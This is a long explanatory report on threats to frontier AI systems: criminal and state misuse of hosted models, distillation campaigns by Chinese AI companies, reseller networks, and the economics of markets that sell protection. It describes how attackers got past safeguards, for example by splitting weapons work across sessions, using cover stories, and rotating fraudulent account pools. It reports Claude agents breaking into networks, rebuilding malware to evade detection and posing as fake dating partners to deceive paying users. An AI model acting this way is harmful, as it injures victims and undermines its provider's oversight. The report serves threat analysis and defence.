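# Security threats to frontier AI systems and the defensive markets they create

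## The threats, the buyers and the conditions for a defensive market

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time, together with the service its developer builds around it. Criminals and state hackers use these systems to attack other people, competitors copy them, and resellers and thieves gain access to them through fake accounts and stolen credentials. Older technologies faced similar threats, and independent firms, such as antivirus companies, began selling protection for some of them. A defensive market is made up of such firms selling protection against one kind of threat. Whether one forms depends on the size of the threat, who loses money when protection fails, and who can supply that protection.

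### Hosted and open-weight models

The core of a frontier AI system is its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Individuals use an account on a website or app. A software firm gets a key, a secret string that its programs attach to every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who steals the key can send requests in the firm's name and at its expense.

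The provider can place safeguards between the customer and the model, meaning any measures that stop the model from giving harmful help. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs classifiers, AI models that look for breaches of its rules during a conversation. It can then steer or stop a reply, warn the user or close the account. A jailbreak is an input that gets past such safeguards.

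Much of this protection is in the service rather than the model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on the same model. Fable is on general sale, and its classifiers pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure companies.

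Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for most business customers who had previously arranged for no storage. Anthropic says this is because some attacks show up only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a single prompt, hoping that one will work. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

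The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer then cannot close a user's account, revoke their key or read logs of their use. The downloaded model retains its trained refusals, but a user with modest skill can remove them with further training. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can also run it privately and remove its refusals.

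### Misuse, theft and abuse

Misuse is the use of an AI system to harm third parties. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts the cases it describes into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Theft means taking a model's weights, or copying its capabilities, without permission, which harms the developer. Abuse means breaking the provider's rules of access, such as by opening fake accounts, reselling access or using stolen keys. It harms the provider or the customer whose key was stolen.

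Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can be both theft and abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes theft when the stronger model's owner has not permitted it. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused operators it links to the Chinese company Alibaba of conducting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in mid-2026, from more than 3,500 accounts it described as fraudulent. If the accusation is right, using the false accounts was abuse and copying Claude's abilities was theft. A reseller who used the same accounts to serve ordinary customers would be committing only abuse.

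What counts as theft is less settled than what counts as abuse. Fortune (2026), covering earlier accusations of the same kind, asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Theft can also lead to misuse. Anthropic argues that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, the theft also endangers people who have never dealt with the company that was robbed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the mechanism is plausible.

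### Who bears the loss

Four questions, most of them with roots in the economics of computer security, help to predict whether independent firms will come to sell protection against a given threat, and how good it will be:

1. Who bears the loss when protection fails?
2. Can a buyer judge the quality of the protection?
3. Can an outsider supply it without access that only the owner has?
4. Does scale favour a large platform over an independent firm?

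The question about loss comes from Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. His 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that insecurity is caused at least as much by perverse incentives as by weak technology. Its first example was disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Countries differ in many ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it is evidence against the idea that security depends only on budget.

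Anderson took a second case from the economist Hal Varian. In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker takes over many people's computers and uses them to flood a website with traffic. A computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used in an attack on Amazon. The damage to Amazon is an external cost, which is the part of a loss that falls on people other than the one who decides how much protection to buy.

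A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a safety measure costs an AI firm $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. The incident would cost the firm $50 million and everyone else $5 billion. The lower risk saves the firm an expected $0.5 million a year, a tenth of what the measure costs, so the firm declines. For society as a whole, including the firm, the expected saving is $50.5 million a year, about ten times the cost.

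The firm in this example knows the odds and has calculated correctly. An outside vendor could not solve the problem by selling the same measure, because the firm would pay at most $0.5 million for it. Making the firm bear more of the loss would change its decision. If its share were $500 million, roughly a tenth of the total, the measure would just break even.

Anderson's paper helped to start a field. *Security Economics*, Anderson's later personal history, dates the first workshop on the subject to June 2002. By 2006, Anderson and Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives were becoming as important to security as technical design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same reasoning to AI. It lists market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risk, and gives the example of sexual imagery made without consent, which harms victims in ways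 the developer does not pay for.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Safety training by the supplier benefits all of those businesses, but the supplier is paid only through negotiated access fees, so it recovers only part of the value it creates. It may therefore invest too little even to maximise the industry's joint profit. The businesses generally invest more than would maximise that profit, because each is trying to outdo the others. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the share of the loss that falls on outsiders is likely to be largest.

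### Whether buyers can judge what they buy

Even a firm that bears the whole loss may be unable to tell good protection from bad. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what happens to a market when buyers can't judge quality. Anderson's paper gives a simple version. A used-car market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are offered for sale. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

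In Akerlof's own model, trade stops completely. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every sale would leave both sides better off. But at a price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value the average car on offer at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys. A market for lemons is one in which buyers cannot judge quality, so poor products drive out good ones and sometimes the market disappears.

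Protection against rare events fits this description unusually well. In the example above, a firm has about an 82% chance of going ten years without an incident if its protection does nothing (a 2% risk a year), and about a 90% chance if the protection works (a 1% risk a year). A buyer that goes ten years without an incident therefore learns almost nothing about whether its protection works.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that counteract the problem. Some of these work poorly in security. A guarantee is worth no more than the assets of the firm behind it, which may not cover a loss of billions. Brand names give firms a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers stop buying, but when incidents are rare, few customers find out that a product is poor.

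That leaves inspection by someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI and concludes that audits and certificates are valuable as signals because they are costly to fake. Anderson's account of security certification suggests that this is too hopeful. Under the Orange Book, the American government's older scheme, the government evaluated products it meant to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so it had a reason to look for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the result satisfactory in none. Disputed cases are not a fair sample of all evaluations, but the argument does not depend on them. A certificate separates good products from bad only if it is harder for the bad ones to get, and a vendor free to choose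 its evaluator can remove most of that difference.

### Access and scale

The question of access comes more from how hosted models work than from economic theory. Anthropic says it detects distillation by comparing IP addresses, payment methods, and the timing and technical details of requests across accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, but only someone who can see all those accounts can detect the pattern.

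Some misuse-detection methods need access to the model as well as the data. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess whether the conversation was safe. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to add a few words. An outside firm would have to obtain the conversation and pay to process all of it again.

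Outside companies that sell security for AI systems still have some openings. A business that builds a product on someone else's model sees its own users' traffic, and Anthropic advises such businesses to store an identifier with each request so that they can trace violations. They can share those records with a security vendor. Red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's consent, often requires little more access than an ordinary customer has. Outsiders have more difficulty when the evidence is scattered across a provider's whole customer base.

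Even where outsiders can take part, scale may work against them. Anderson used network economics to explain why information technology tends towards dominant firms. A product gains value as more people use it, the first copy costs a great deal and later copies almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Security software is also expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and its makers can learn from attacks on all their customers. A platform with existing customers can add protection to its products at little cost. Varian proposed making network operators pay for denial-of-service attacks coming from their networks, and expected that some would then include defensive software in their subscriptions.

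An independent firm's one distinct advantage is that it can serve rival platforms and see attacks on all of them. Anthropic confirmed some of its distillation findings with industry partners who had noticed the same actors, and it now shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. A neutral firm could in principle run that exchange as a business, but it will have less to sell if the platforms keep sharing information directly with each other.

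### An industry, a profit and less harm

People who predict a defensive market often conflate three claims: that an industry will appear, that it will be profitable, and that it will reduce harm. Each can be true without the next. Common Criteria evaluators were an industry with paying customers, but on Anderson's evidence some of their certificates gave users little protection. In the example of the $5 million measure, protection worth $50.5 million a year to society could earn its seller no more than $0.5 million, so a highly useful industry might never cover its costs. Competition can also keep products that find buyers from being profitable, because it tends to push the price of software towards the cost of copying it, which is almost nothing.

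Harm can also decrease without a new industry. Anderson pointed out that if half the serious flaws in a large program were of one type, a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) might remove all the flaws of that type. Anthropic's self-assessment is a current example of protection that no independent firm sells.

A thriving insurance market does not necessarily reduce attacks, though policymakers easily assume that it does. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that a robust market in cybersecurity insurance could reduce the number of successful attacks. The department reasoned that insurers would offer more cover to clients who took preventive measures and would base premiums on how well each client protected itself. Both mechanisms require insurers to judge the quality of a client's security, which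 buyers of security also find hard. Insurers that cannot do this may still sell policies at a profit without reducing attacks.

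## Criminals and state hackers using hosted AI models

Most public evidence on the misuse of hosted models comes from the companies that run them. These companies monitor their users, ban those they catch and publish accounts of selected cases. Accounts published between August 2025 and November 2026 describe attackers giving models a growing share of the work, from writing hacking tools to carrying out break-ins.

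### The first reported cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who ran an extortion campaign with Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run commands on a computer. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into networks, sorted the stolen files, analysed victims' finances to set the ransom demands, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity, but did not say whether any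 victim paid.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described hackers who had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, from the trade publication MSSP Alert, reported that the group had Chinese state backing. It also reported that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps by themselves) did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt.

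The percentage measures effort, not importance. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, found that people set the campaign's direction and controlled the final removal of data.

### Google's threat trackers

Google runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, so its analysts also see attacks made with other companies' models. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had begun using malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running.

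The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is attack code for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, so it was useful only to someone who already had a valid login. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score, but did not think Gemini was involved. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped them before they started.

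By September the series was describing whole operations. Citing that edition, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November Google described a tool called exploit_agent that could succeed without human help. The tools were fast at the expense of stealth and left plenty of traces for investigators.

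### Espionage, extortion and fraud in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides the areas of harm already mentioned, the report also covers conventional weapons and distillation by rival AI companies. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and not the stronger Fable and Mythos.

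In one Russian espionage operation, hackers used Claude at every stage, from researching targets and sending deceptive emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic's evidence on the hackers matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. When a security product detected the hackers' malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. People chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions.

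The group went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied mail from at least eight, and took the complete software kit for a drone vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic banned the actors it identified but does not say how it first noticed this operation. Attackers used to need days of skilled work to get around each new malware detection, and much of the value of security software came from forcing them to do that work. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write them.

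A second set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate searched 1.8 million mobile apps for login details that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then collected digital passes to the systems of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The criminals also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a payment. They gave the agents general goals and often did not understand the systems the agents were working in. Some attacks used keys to AI services stolen from earlier victims. Anthropic detected and banned the accounts and contacted victims, authorities and other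 companies.

The main fraud case was a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. The studio hired real people, roughly one for every three invented ones, to make the video calls that Claude could not. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and it stayed in character in virtually every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness. Most of the studio's Claude accounts came from reseller networks, which Anthropic often detects through signs of account abuse rather than by reading conversations.

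Anthropic lost little in any of these operations. The harm fell on ministries, companies, cardholders and app users, so it was largely an externality for Anthropic. The company has other reasons to police its models, including its reputation and the prospect of regulation. The victims could have bought protection for their own systems from the existing security industry, but they could not have bought better monitoring of Claude.

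### What 832 banned accounts did

Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein give a broader picture by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An account can appear in several rows of the table.

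| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | about 55% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% |

Most of these users were preparing attacks. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, which was a large part of the Russian and ShinyHunters operations.

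Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study period to 56% in the second. The company considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

That reading needs some caution because, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and these may differ from the others Anthropic banned. Only 30 of the risk score's 100 points are for impact, which can be potential or actual. The rest are for the user's intent, skill (which Claude itself grades) and evasion, and for how much the model and its interface could contribute.

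The activities behind the score changed much less than the score did. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's systems rose 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while its use for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access) fell 8.6%. The median user drew on 16 techniques in both periods. One possible explanation is that many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium risk.

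The study's finding on skill is more persuasive. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, so investigators can now tell little about an attacker's ability from the range of their methods. They used to treat a wide range as a sign of a well-funded group.

### Rising capability and limited effect

Attempts at misuse are much easier to document than their results. Anthropic describes six cases of weapons-related work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It split the work across many sessions to hide the purpose, and the safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has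 no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

Influence operations have also used AI to produce a lot of material with little apparent effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of what Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in May 2026 that AI had given such campaigns no breakthrough capability. In Anthropic's cases, the campaigns that had more effect already had an audience through state radio or television.

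Biology is the hardest area to judge because the same research can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's five biological cases involve working scientists, and the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, a researcher studying bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks because its classifiers blocked the riskiest work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

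The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to do tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks imitated a sequence of work used in virus research. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

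Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about small improvements or about experts, and the models are now more than a year old. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance for its current ones.

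The evidence of harm is stronger for hacking, since the victims in the Russian and ShinyHunters cases lost data. But Anthropic reports that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious ones. Groups like these were breaking into organisations before they had AI. The case reports cannot show how many of the break-ins would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe the same attackers working without a model.

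### What providers cannot see

A provider sees only its own users, and often only part of what they do. Anthropic can see someone plan an influence campaign and write the material, but has to rely on outside research to learn what happened after publication. Outsiders sometimes see a campaign first. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

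Because companies choose which cases of misuse to publish, their reports are a poor basis for judging trends or estimating how common misuse is. If Anthropic picks the most novel cases for each report, successive reports will show growing sophistication even if ordinary misuse hardly changes. Anthropic and Google also sell AI and security products to defenders, and alarming cases help to sell them. Neither problem is a reason to doubt the individual cases.

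Bans also have a limited effect on determined users. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request related to research to make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them. The platform's operator was back within days, and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

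Some users need the hosted model only while they are building something. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models inside the country, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant did not affect it. The Yemeni group had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

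### The open-weight lag

How long monitoring can help depends partly on how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are now some months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). Such estimates are based on benchmarks, which may not reflect how well a model can carry out a long break-in.

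When open-weight models lag hosted models by a few months, monitoring can delay an attacker's access to a given capability but cannot prevent it permanently. Suppose a hosted model can run a certain kind of attack in January and open-weight models can do so by July. From then on, attackers with enough hardware can run it privately, and the provider will see only those who keep using its model. Defenders benefit only if they use the delay, for example to fix the flaws that the new model can find. Monitoring keeps some value as long as the gap lasts, because the provider can still watch for whatever its newest model does better.

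The delay looks short because the attackers in Anthropic's September report did not need the strongest models. Open-weight models can support similar operations once they match Haiku, Sonnet or Opus as they were in the first half of 2026.

Many attackers still prefer hosted models. The operator of the biology platform already had other models for the questions that Claude refused, but still went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude. Hosted models save users the cost of hardware, and their remaining advantage in quality seems to be worth some risk of detection. However, Anthropic's data does not include attackers who have moved entirely to open-weight models, so it cannot show how many have left.

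### Official forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and more intense attacks. It considered it unlikely (a probability of roughly 25% to 35% on the British government's scale) that advanced attacks would be automated from end to end before 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved.

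The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using general-purpose AI, but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

Since Google's November account of exploit_agent, the statement that nobody had reported such an attack is out of date. Whether the account also contradicts the British forecast depends on what "advanced" means. The term usually implies patient, concealed work, and an attack that leaves obvious traces falls well short of that. In the more sophisticated Russian espionage, people still chose the targets. Even so, the forecast ran to 2027, and attackers had automated much of the process by the end of 2026.

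The British agency also predicted a growing divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. The natural customers for new security products are organisations that can afford better protection, while those that fall behind may need it more but have less money to spend on it.

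## Distillation campaigns against American AI companies

A developer loses little when hackers use its hosted model to attack someone else, but distillation harms it directly because a competitor gets some of the benefit of its research without paying. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale, often through networks of fake accounts. Nearly all the figures on these campaigns come from the accusers.

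### Why a model's answers are worth copying

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. The student's developer pays for the answers and for training on them, whereas the teacher's developer had to pay for experiments, carefully chosen training data and a great deal of computing.

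Answers that show the model's reasoning are especially valuable to distillers. A student model trained on a worked maths solution, for example, can imitate every step rather than only the final answer. For this reason, *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, describes the threat as greatest for reasoning models. Developers usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so distillers look for ways to make the model write it out in full.

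A strong model can also grade a student model's attempts at a task. The student tries the task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Much of the saving comes from reusing answers. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a former Alibaba engineer says the attraction is that one expensive query can be put to use repeatedly. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

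*DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, estimates that copying a model's capabilities can cost as little as tens of dollars, for a few thousand queries. That is plausible only for a narrow skill and a student model that is already competent. Reuters found that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers who use it still need advanced computing power.

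### The accusations of February 2026

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1. It reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train, a small fraction of what American companies were spending.

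In February 2026, three American companies reported distillation campaigns against their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. The group had seen similar attempts by companies and researchers all over the world, not only in China. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had used other companies' routing services to hide their access.

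Anthropic gave the most detailed account, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished ones. It also collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

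Anthropic says it used technical details of the requests to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that such details also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If so, there is little doubt who was behind those accounts. The purpose of the requests must be inferred. Engineers at an AI company might use Claude for ordinary programming, but they would have little reason to send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt unless they were collecting data.

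### Alibaba and the September report

The White House repeated the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, blamed mostly China-based groups in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (Uren, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

By September, Anthropic had linked further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. In the largest, operators affiliated with Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Alibaba used the results to train three versions of Qwen. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

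Anthropic published counts for five of the seven companies. The periods differ in length, so the last column of the table shows each company's daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
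| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The Alibaba total is hard to reconcile with an earlier count. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported on June 24 that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. If that count ran up to the day of the report, Alibaba would have needed at least 122 million more exchanges in the remaining 37 days to reach the September total. That is about 3.3 million a day, but Anthropic says the campaign peaked at just under 3 million. Either the June count stopped some weeks before the report or Anthropic later traced more traffic to Alibaba. Neither would be surprising, but outsiders can't check.

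Some of the distillation traffic also served customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools. Both companies saved exchanges for training.

Those customers were harmed too, because their data went to an American company, probably without their knowledge. The forwarded material included working login details for a Russian government database. Another user, who Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person.

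### The American agencies' advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory containing the American government's most detailed accusation. The NSA is America's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

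The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic made in February, when it said that the Chinese companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

At least one of the agencies' claims cannot be right as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek updated its models after their first release, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one. But neither American model can explain how well R1 performed at its release.

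### The resellers

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the accused companies needed intermediaries, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. These proxy services forward customers' requests through their own accounts and pass back the replies. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

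Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers offering Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. Sellers can afford this because they use stolen credentials, substitute other models for the one ordered, and sell customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Willison (2026), describing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, also lists free trials, unprotected customer-support chatbots and stolen credit cards as sources of supply. The software that spreads requests across accounts is free, open-source and legitimate in itself.

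Qian argues in ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic and the White House misread this market by treating proxies as tools a few AI labs designed for extraction. Transfer stations advertise openly on shopping and messaging platforms, and the labs are a small part of the trade. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) supports this. It identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 research papers, many of them from places where access to the original models is restricted, but could not identify the operators of 15 of the services.

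If Qian is right, stopping the labs would not close the resellers, because ordinary customers would keep them in business. The labs could then keep buying from the resellers. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Such transcripts are hard to protect because the customers who produced them were asking ordinary questions, so their traffic may not show the repetition that reveals a distillation campaign.

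### Who built the defences

Anthropic mainly defends itself by looking for connections between accounts. When it links a group of accounts to one proxy network, it tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all together. It also uses classifiers to detect requests designed to extract training data. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on protecting image generators, notes that Claude Fable 5 passes such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also warns that a careful attacker can evade such detectors because they rely on assumptions about behaviour.

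Users whose accounts show signs of resale or access from an unsupported country may have to prove their identity or lose the account. Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities and other companies.

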